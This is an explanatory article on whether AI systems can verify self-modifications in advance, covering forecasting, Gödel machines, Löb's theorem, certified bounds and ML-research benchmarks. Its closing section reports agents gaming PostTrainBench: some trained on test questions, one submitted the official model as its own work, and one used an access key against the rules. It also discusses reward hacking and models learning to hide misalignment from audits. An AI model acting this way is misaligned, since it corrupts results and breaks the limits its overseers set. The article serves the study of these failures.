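# Will AI systems be able to verify their own modifications before they can make them?

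## What it means to verify a modification before making it

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build AI. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This could become a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. AISI calls such a loop recursive self-improvement if it needs no human intervention. Others use the term more loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), applies it to any system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and uses the revised system to make more.

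A modification is any lasting change to an AI system's weights, training data, training code or the software around the model. AI systems already make such changes. Whether they can also work out beforehand what a change will do depends a good deal on what "verify" and "beforehand" mean.

### How developers make and change a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The size of the error is called the loss, and the procedure for reducing it is called gradient descent. BlueDot's *How does AI learn*, an introductory text, applies the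 same procedure to predicting the price of a house from its floor space and number of bedrooms. The model's behaviour comes from the data and the procedure, and nobody writes it by hand, so it can surprise the people who chose both.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The dataset can be very small compared with those used in pretraining. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) changed the manner of five models with just two passes through 1,617 conversations.

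Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to copy. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training procedure then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because only the score guides this process, training also strengthens any trick that raises the score while defeating the purpose of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

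A developer can also edit the training code instead of the data. The edit might change the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, or switch off learning in one part of the network. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) switched off learning from step 150 onwards in the table of numbers that turns words into input for the model. An edit like this takes a few lines of code and can alter every weight in the finished model.

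The last kind of change alters an agent's scaffold and leaves the model's weights as they are. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model act on files, websites and other programs. Zhou and colleagues call the scaffold a harness and count the agent's memory and stored instructions as parts of it. In DGM, one of the systems they survey, a coding agent edits its own program while the underlying model stays the same. In SEAL, another system in the survey, a model writes training material for itself, and fine-tuning on that material changes its weights. A person can read DGM's edits line by line, but would learn almost nothing from reading SEAL's weight changes, because they are a very large number of tiny numerical shifts.

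### Proof, prediction and trial

Proving something about a modified system means deriving mathematically that the system has a stated property in every case the statement covers. This requires an exact statement of the property and an exact description of the system. For a scaffold edit, both can exist before anyone runs the new code. A programmer might prove, for instance, that the edited agent can never write outside one folder. Proving something about fine-tuning in advance is much harder, because the new weights do not exist until training ends. A proof finished before training would have to cover the training process itself, and many of the properties people care about, such as honesty, have no exact statement.

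An advance prediction is a statement about what a modification will do, made before the training run or at least before its results are known. It is often expressed as a probability. Because it can be wrong, its value depends on the track record of the person or system that made it.

Testing a modification on a copy means duplicating the system, changing the duplicate, measuring it, and only then deciding whether it should replace the original. Zhou and colleagues describe the whole self-improvement loop this way. In each round, the current system generates a candidate, some process collects feedback on it, and a rule decides which version enters the next round. The feedback may come from reading the candidate's code or running it.

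Whether testing a copy counts as verifying a modification "before making it" is partly a matter of definition, but the timing has practical consequences. By the time the test result arrives, the modified system exists and the developer has paid to train it. The test comes early enough to keep a bad version from reaching users or taking over the old version's work, but too late to avoid the cost of the training run or the creation of a dangerous model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *Alignment Forecasting* on this limitation. They describe standard practice as training on a dataset, auditing the resulting model and using more safety training to fix the problems found, which means a misaligned model has to exist before anyone can catch it. They propose reading the dataset before training and forecasting the failures.

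The title question has at least three answers, depending on what counts as verifying a change beforehand. If testing a modified copy counts, AI systems will be able to verify changes at about the same time as they can make them, because a system that can make a change can usually also make it to a copy and run some tests. If "before" means before the training run, only proof and prediction qualify. Those two abilities may also arrive at different times, since a system that predicts training runs well may be unable to prove anything about them.

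### What there is to predict

Verifying a modification can mean checking whether it will improve the model's performance, such as by lowering its loss or helping it solve more coding problems or answer more exam questions correctly. It can also mean checking how the model will behave in general, including in situations that the people who planned the change never considered. A modification can do well on one of these checks and very badly on the other.

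The published version of the warmth experiment, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), shows that a modified model can keep its scores on standard exams and still become less accurate elsewhere. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. The researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the content meant to stay the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. The warm models did about as well as the originals on exams of broad knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), except that the smallest model lost 8.6 percentage points on MMLU. A developer who looked only at those exams would mostly have seen nothing wrong. But on questions about medicine, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and trivia,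 the warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

To test whether warmth or further training caused the damage, the same team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold, terse style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The researchers concede that warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, but fine-tuning in itself does not explain the damage.

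Performance is easier to predict than behaviour, if only because someone has already chosen how to measure it. Behaviour has no fixed list of measures, so a forecaster has to think of the right question as well as answer it.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three levels of understanding that a person or a model can have of a component of training, from lowest to highest: being able to describe it, being able to write working code for it, and being able to anticipate its effect on a run. Warmup, for example, is the common practice of starting with a very small learning rate and raising it over the first part of training. Many people can explain warmup, and a coding agent can add it to a program in seconds. But the loss may hardly move while the learning rate is still small, and someone with only the first two levels of understanding could think the flat curve means the model has finished learning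 and stop a healthy run.

A system that improves its own training needs the highest level, anticipation, because proposing a change to the training procedure takes almost no computing power, while running it to find out its effect can take a great deal. Suppose an agent writes a hundred plausible proposals overnight and has the computing power to try five. It can produce the hundred by describing and implementing changes, but it has to anticipate their effects to pick the five. Zhao and colleagues add that forecasts for untried designs, which are the ones a self-improving system would be working on, have to come from understanding the mechanism rather than from recall.

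Their scale concerns the training curve, though, and therefore performance. A loss curve for one of the warm models would have shown it learning its dataset well. An agent could predict that curve and still be far from able to predict how the model would behave.

### A thousand rows of friendly advice

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make its chatbot more pleasant. The agent proposes fine-tuning the chatbot on 1,000 rows, each pairing a user's request for advice with a friendly reply. It can write the rows and the training script in an afternoon. To know in advance what the change will do, the agent would need to answer all of the following questions.

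| What the agent would have to know | Proof | Advance prediction | Test on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the script leave the original model's files untouched? | Possible, since the property is exact | Rarely needed | Easy |
| Where will the loss settle? | No practical method | Possible from the settings and from similar past runs | Exact, once the run is over |
| Will the replies become friendlier? | "Friendly" has no exact statement | Easy, since the rows show it directly | Yes, with human raters or a warmth measure |
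| Will knowledge and mathematics hold up? | No practical method | A fair guess from past runs | Yes, with standard exams |
| Will the chatbot agree with users who are wrong? | No practical method | Hard, since every row may look harmless | Yes, if the testers put false beliefs into the questions |
| Will it get worse in ways that have nothing to do with advice? | No practical method | Hardest | Only for the failures on the testers' list |

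The problem is in the last two rows of the table. An agent could read all thousand rows of its data and still miss the fault. In the warmth experiment, the rewritten replies were supposed to keep the original content, so the fault need not have been visible in any single row. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives an example of the result. Asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". Chen and colleagues built a dataset even closer to the agent's proposal, with 1,000 rows of business advice in which the reply first applauds a flawed plan. They kept only replies that an AI safety monitor would let through, so an agent that checked its rows with a similar monitor would find nothing to remove.

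Training on narrow flawed data can also cause broad bad behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Even the side effects of training for warmth are still unsettled. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth fine-tuning does make models easier to persuade to produce harmful output, and investigates whether the way the training data are written is the cause. Forecasts made from the dataset alone call for some caution, since even tests of the finished models can leave two teams with different impressions.

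### How to score a forecaster

Suppose the agent or another model makes such forecasts. The usual way to grade them uses three quantities, which small numbers can illustrate.

The base rate is how often an event happens. In Chen and colleagues' test cases, fine-tuning produced the failure in question about 22% of the time. A forecaster that always answers "no" is therefore right about 78% of the time without examining any of the cases. Accuracy alone is a poor guide when the base rate is far from one half, so Chen and colleagues also measure accuracy on a rebalanced set in which half the cases are failures.

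The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For example, suppose an agent forecasts whether each of five datasets will make a model sycophantic. Two of them do, and the agent had given those 0.6 and 0.3. It had given the other three 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.19. The agent did better than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25. In a setting with a base rate of 22%, however, always answering 0.22 scores about 0.17, so a forecaster there has to beat that score instead.

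AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how a forecaster ranks the cases. It is the chance that the forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, there are six ways to pair a harmful dataset with a harmless one. The agent ranked five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, giving 0.3 to the harmful dataset and 0.5 to the harmless one, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The best models of Zhao and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.73 when picking out training runs that were just about to fail, which means they ranked a failing run above a healthy one roughly three times in four.

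The Brier score can get worse while the AUROC stays the same. If the agent had halved all five of its probabilities, their order would not have changed, so neither would the AUROC, but the Brier score would have risen to about 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 every time. A high AUROC is enough for deciding which dataset to inspect first, but deciding whether to train at all requires probabilities that match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

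### What follows from having to try

A system that can change itself but cannot predict the effects has to learn by trial and error. Human researchers have built most of machine learning this way, and it may be the sensible method when a trial takes few resources, stays contained and can easily be undone.

The more changes a system tries, the more reliable its test needs to be. Suppose a test on a copy misses a harmful change one time in twenty. That may be tolerable for a single harmful change. If the system generates fifty harmful changes over a year and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, since a system that keeps whatever scores best will tend to find the changes its test misses. Chen and colleagues raise a related worry that repeatedly fixing the failures found in each audit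 can fit the model to the audit, and may even train it to hide its misalignment instead of removing it.

In a self-improving system, an adopted change also alters whatever proposes and checks the next one. If the friendly chatbot were the agent itself, becoming slightly more agreeable could make it less critical of its own later proposals, and it might write less strict tests for them. A forecast made before the first run would come from a system the change had not yet affected.

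## What can be proved about a modified system

A system that adopted only proven changes would avoid harmful ones that a test might miss, as long as the proofs established the right property. Schmidhuber (2003) worked out how such a system could operate in *Gödel Machines*.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs, starting from a list of axioms, which are statements the machine takes as true without proof. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial code is, how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, and what resources each action uses. They also define utility, the quantity the machine should maximise. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the expected total reward from now until the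 end of the machine's life. The code can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

The proof searcher writes a candidate replacement for some part of the machine's software, possibly for the searcher itself, and tries to prove a "target theorem" about it:

*utility of switching to the new program at time t > utility of carrying on with the old program at time t*

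The machine switches if it finds a proof before time t. The proof only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, not their values. For example, if a new subroutine does the same work as the old one in half the time, it may be easy to prove that the time saved over the rest of the machine's life exceeds the time spent installing it.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from the right-hand side of that inequality. Keeping the old program means continuing the search, so its utility includes the value of every better replacement the machine might find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it from true axioms. Any switch the machine makes is therefore better than waiting, given its axioms and its definition of utility. The argument also covers later rewrites, because the utility of switching includes the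 effects of any changes the new program later makes.

None of this guarantees that the machine will ever improve. Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system able to express arithmetic cannot prove every true statement. Even a machine with unlimited computing power must therefore ignore good changes whose value it cannot prove, and a machine with limited power also ignores those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber is not worried by this because he thinks humans cannot do much without a proof either. That seems wrong for machine learning. Researchers adopted warmup and most other standard techniques because training runs went better with them. A Gödel machine could do the same only if its axioms let it turn such evidence into a proof about expected utility.

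The search is also extremely slow at first. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If a program of twelve instructions, each drawn from a set of ten, would find the proof in one second, its share is about one part in 10^12, and the search could take on the order of 30,000 years. The theory treats this factor as a constant and ignores it. The machine may rewrite its searcher to go faster, but it first has to find a proof that the rewrite helps. The self-editing agents that people have built use tests instead of proofs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps a rewrite of its own code if scores on hidden tests go up.

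### Löb's theorem

Many of the most valuable rewrites would produce a more capable reasoner, and it is hard for a system to prove anything about the future decisions of a reasoner more capable than itself. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises their starting point, the Vingean principle, which holds that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about the successor in more general terms, which Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection. People often reason this way. LessWrong's article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible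 games, which gave them good reason to expect it to play to win.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, blocks the obvious general argument that an agent relying on proof could make for trusting its successor. The argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning must be sound too.

Let T be a proof system strong enough for arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. T is said to trust itself about φ if it can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true". As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, Löb's theorem implies that T can trust itself in this sense only about statements it can already prove.

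The derivation needs three properties of T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions. Write □a for "T proves a". If T proves a, then T proves □a (necessitation). T proves that □(a → b) and □a together imply □b (axiom K). T proves □a → □□a (axiom 4). The derivation also uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. By construction, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
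2. Necessitation and axiom K turn this into □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Axiom 4 supplies □ψ → □□ψ, which leaves □ψ → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T trusts itself about φ, so it proves □φ → φ. With line 3, T proves □ψ → φ.
5. Line 4 is exactly what ψ states, so T proves ψ. By necessitation it also proves □ψ.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as "0 = 1", then any system that can prove its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

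Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if each generation of an agent passes it on to the next. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can prove that if the successor takes some action b, then T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b *is* safe, the agent must also prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove that only if it already proves that b is safe. To approve the successor in general, the agent would need T to prove that every action the successor might take is safe, including the dangerous ones, and a system that can prove dangerous actions safe offers no protection. The agent therefore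 cannot endorse a successor that follows its own rule, even if there is nothing wrong with the rule.

A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty whenever justifying a rewrite depends on the soundness of proofs that the rewritten machine will find later. Related problems also arise outside systems for arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

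### Ways round the obstacle

A proof system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Suppose T₁ is a system T₀ plus the axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true", T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₉. This is of limited use for self-improvement, because every successor has a weaker proof system than its parent and the chain ends after ten generations.

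*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a different tradeoff, adding a notion of assertibility to the formal language. This lets an agent accept a successor's conclusions as long as the successor thinks but does not act. For an agent that edits itself, this could mean not being allowed to change some parts of its code.

*Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a later MIRI workshop, reports that the solutions known by then handled Löb's obstacle and the related procrastination paradox, but calls them "by no means satisfactory". In the procrastination paradox, an agent keeps putting off a task because it can prove that its successor will do it, and every successor reasons the same way. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they had no better formal model of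 general reasoning about a successor.

Löb's theorem may be easier to avoid for agents that reason with probabilities, since the theorem concerns proof, and being confident in a successor is a weaker claim. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove several tiling theorems for such agents. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face. In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. It then never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already made every decision, so it doesn't need to trust its later self, and because no powerful agent could plan this way.

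They also prove a version for an agent that makes one choice at a time without knowing its later choices. This version fits the Vingean principle better but requires strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not force further modifications. The agent must also judge the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

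Logical induction might eventually give such agents more realistic beliefs. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, such that no easily found set of bets can exploit the probabilities. So far it does not combine well with updateless decision theory, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent would also need probabilities for descriptions of its own complete state of belief, but those descriptions are always far longer than any statement it has assigned a probability to by that time. Demski and colleagues sketch some remedies but expect even the improved theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

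*Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives up certainty and describes a hypothetical estimator that weighs arguments which later arguments can overturn. Such an estimator could perhaps revise its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, without seeing the argument, and Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out. But the estimate would be a forecast, and like any forecast it would need a track record.

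Even without their awkward assumptions, these theorems would prove little about today's systems. They show when an agent with a known decision rule has no motive to change that rule. A language model has no decision rule that anyone wrote down, and fine-tuning can change its behaviour whether or not the model has a motive to change.

### Rice's theorem and the finite network

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never prints a password". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. People sometimes cite the theorem as a reason why nobody could ever verify an AI system.

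The theorem still allows a method that works for many programs and answers "don't know" for the rest, and programmers can design software so that it is easy to verify. The theorem also depends on programs that can run forever and take inputs of any length. A neural network with fixed weights and a maximum input length does a limited amount of arithmetic and stops. It has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about the Gödel machine, which only has to deal with the limited number of events that fit into its lifetime.

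Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a language model, because every input could in principle be checked, but in practice there are far too many to check. A model that reads prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible prompts, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Any practical proof therefore has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once.

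The same goes for training. A fine-tuning run with fixed data, code and random numbers is a finite computation, so a proof about the finished weights exists in principle before the run begins. But the only general way to construct that proof is to work through the training steps, which amounts to doing the training. Schmidhuber's design allows for such cases by letting the machine read part of its own memory and accept the contents as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

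### Certified bounds for neural networks

Proofs about finished networks usually establish a certified bound, a guarantee that the output stays within some range for every input in a given region. A common example is a guarantee that a classifier will give the same answer for an image after any change smaller than a stated size.

A tiny network shows how a bound on the output can be certified. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the sum of the two units. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit lies between 0 and 1, and the output can be at most 2. These few steps of arithmetic certify the bound for infinitely many possible inputs.

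The bound is also too loose. The two differences have opposite signs, so at most one unit can be above zero at a time, and the true maximum is 1. A developer who needed the output to stay below 1.5 could not use this bound to certify the network, even though the network is safe. In a deep network, the gap between the bound and the true maximum can grow from layer to layer until the bound is useless.

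An exact answer has to account for every combination of units being on or off. Two units have four combinations, and 300 units have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Good verification programs rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve every other problem in the class called NP, and nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify, especially if its developers trained it with verification in mind.

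Katz and colleagues tested their verification program on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. Such programs have since become much better. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, has included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. These results are less relevant to language models than the network's size suggests, because the certificates for large classifiers cover only small changes to particular images. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a proof that slightly altering one particular prompt does not change the reply.

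In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how well a model performs overall. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list. Four numbers, each taking one of 64 values, make about 16.8 million possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest kind of proof. Gross and colleagues studied how the models worked inside and used what they learned to write shorter proofs that the accuracy was at least some value. Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower minimum accuracy, and a more faithful account of the model's mechanism gave a better guarantee for the same length.

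Their main difficulty was noise. A trained network follows its mechanism only approximately, and a short proof has to allow for the worst case of every small deviation, which adds up. Wilson Wu and colleagues later used the same approach on networks that had learned the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. Those networks are also tiny, and their task has a known right answer for every input. Interpretability researchers have no comparably complete account of how a large language model works, so they have little to build a short proof from.

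### What better provers can and cannot do

Formal proofs used to take experts a great deal of time. AI systems have become good enough at mathematics to write them, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, simple program can check each step. This might seem to remove the main obstacle to proving properties of a modified system.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a design for self-modifying systems based on this idea. A proposer, which may be a language model, submits a change along with a proof that the change obeys some policy. A gate checks the proof and admits or refuses the change. In Amin's demonstration, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the policy is that everything that already worked must keep giving the same result. The gate admits a change that gives a meaning to expressions starting with a number, so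 that "(2 3 4)" means 2 × 3 × 4, because such expressions had no result before and "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that this change obeys the policy.

This largely avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, because the gate checks one proof about one change at a time and never has to establish that all future proofs will be sound. But the checker has to stay fixed. Amin allows a gate's policy to change, but only if another gate one level up approves, so something at the top still has to be trusted without a proof from within the system.

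For changes to an agent's scaffold, the optimists have a good case. Whether an edited agent can contact an unapproved server or ignore a stop command depends on ordinary code, so an AI system could prove the answer once someone has specified how the operating system and the tools behave. Because these proofs take little effort, it is realistic to require one for every edit.

Better provers help less with fine-tuning. Certified bounds and compact proofs require finished weights, so they could provide a much stronger check than a test, but only on a copy that someone has already trained. A network full of small irregularities may also have no short proof for a better prover to find.

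Deciding what to prove is also difficult. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone with an AI general running a war. Existing methods could check that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general's job depends on strategies that nobody has thought of yet, so there is no similar list of rules to check. The agenda argues that nobody could plausibly write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. It also warns against penalising "deception" under a technical definition, since a capable system could avoid whatever the definition covers and still have a reason to deceive.

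The problem appears when we try to write "not deceptive" as a formal property of the friendly chatbot. "It never states anything false" is too strict, because honest mistakes are not deception, and it would require a complete list of truths. "It never states anything it believes to be false" is closer, but nobody can yet define exactly which pattern of numbers inside the network counts as a belief. A developer could instead train a second network to score replies for deception and try to prove that the chatbot's score stays below 0.1 on every prompt. That property is exact, but it only covers the second network's scores, so a chatbot could satisfy it and still deceive in ways that network doesn't detect.

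Proof can still be useful for safety despite this objection. A developer who cannot prove that a model is honest may still be able to prove that it has no access to its own training code, which would limit the damage a dishonest model could do. But the company in the earlier example wanted to know whether a thousand friendly replies would make its chatbot agree with people who are wrong. No one has yet stated that question formally, let alone found a way to prove the answer before training.

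## Benchmarks of AI systems doing machine learning research

AI agents already fine-tune models without proving anything about the result. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well they do this. In a typical benchmark, the agent gets a task, such as raising a small model's score on a mathematics exam, and a budget of time and computing power. When the budget runs out, a program scores what the agent has produced. The researchers then compare the score with a human reference, which may be experts' work on the same task or a model that a company has released.

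Agents' results depend heavily on how the benchmark is designed. A short time budget favours agents, because they write code much faster than people. A reference that people built for another purpose may be easy to beat. Agents can also usually measure their progress as they work by running the scoring program or something close to it.

Two older benchmarks are MLE-bench and RE-Bench. MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset, and agents have since reached medal level in up to 47% of them. RE-Bench, from the AI testing organisation METR, sets research engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes a task in which agents had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet,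 both models from 2024, each found a faster solution than any of the nine human experts. METR warned that its tasks were smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a bigger job, post-training a language model. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent receives a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a GPU widely used for AI, but no training data or starter code. It may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or start from a different model. The benchmark pairs four base models, each with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, with seven target benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

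In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The agent first tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then found a dataset online and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and fixed an error caused by a missing file, and the model then scored 28.7%. A final run on 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The whole attempt used 9 hours and 20 minutes of GPU time and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's own model.

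The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training improved the score less. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score is that of the version the model's developer post-trained. One point on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, counts about as much as three points on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly.

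In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 32.9% and the open-weight model Kimi K3 with 32.0%. The best agent had therefore closed about a third of the gap between the base models and the official versions by March and about two-thirds by November.

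| Target benchmark (scores in %) | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6, March | GPT-5.6 Sol, November | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
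| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

Early gains are easy because base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, which a short round of fine-tuning can fix. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base models' score to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought agents would need reinforcement learning, the outputs of stronger models or new ideas to go much further. GPT-5.6 Sol has passed 30%, though the models it trained are still far behind the official versions in competition mathematics and creative writing.

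The agents did beat the official versions in three cases that Rank and colleagues highlight. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of function calling, where Google's own version scored 67%. An agent also brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, compared with 84% for the official model. In the third case, the scores were 33% for the agent's version and 31% for the official one on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. The agents used far less computing power than the companies did, but they also had a much easier goal. Google needed one model that could chat, write code, handle many languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent only had to make it good at calling functions.

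Scores also depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, which is hardly better than no training. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 human-written procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records, and its average score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%.

More recent agents have caught up with human references on some other tasks. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has six tasks, including pretraining, which *PostTrainBench* does not cover. It compares each agent's result with that of a human-built system on the same hardware. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, beat the human-built system on five tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth, post-training, with 0.533 against 0.539. In pretraining it reached a perplexity of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the human-built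 system. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Most of the other ten agents did much worse.

### Agents that cheat

In the *PostTrainBench* experiments, a language model reviewed each run's code and data for cheating, and any run it flagged got the base model's score. It flagged 23 runs by five of the agents added in a later round of testing. The most common trick was to download the test questions and train on them. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the GPQA test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. After several failed training runs, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model as its own work.

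Some of the cheating was harder to spot. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data, in one case changing only the function names, by adding a suffix. It also studied which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was allowed to use an OpenAI access key only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key for this anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text that GPT-5.1 Codex Max could see.

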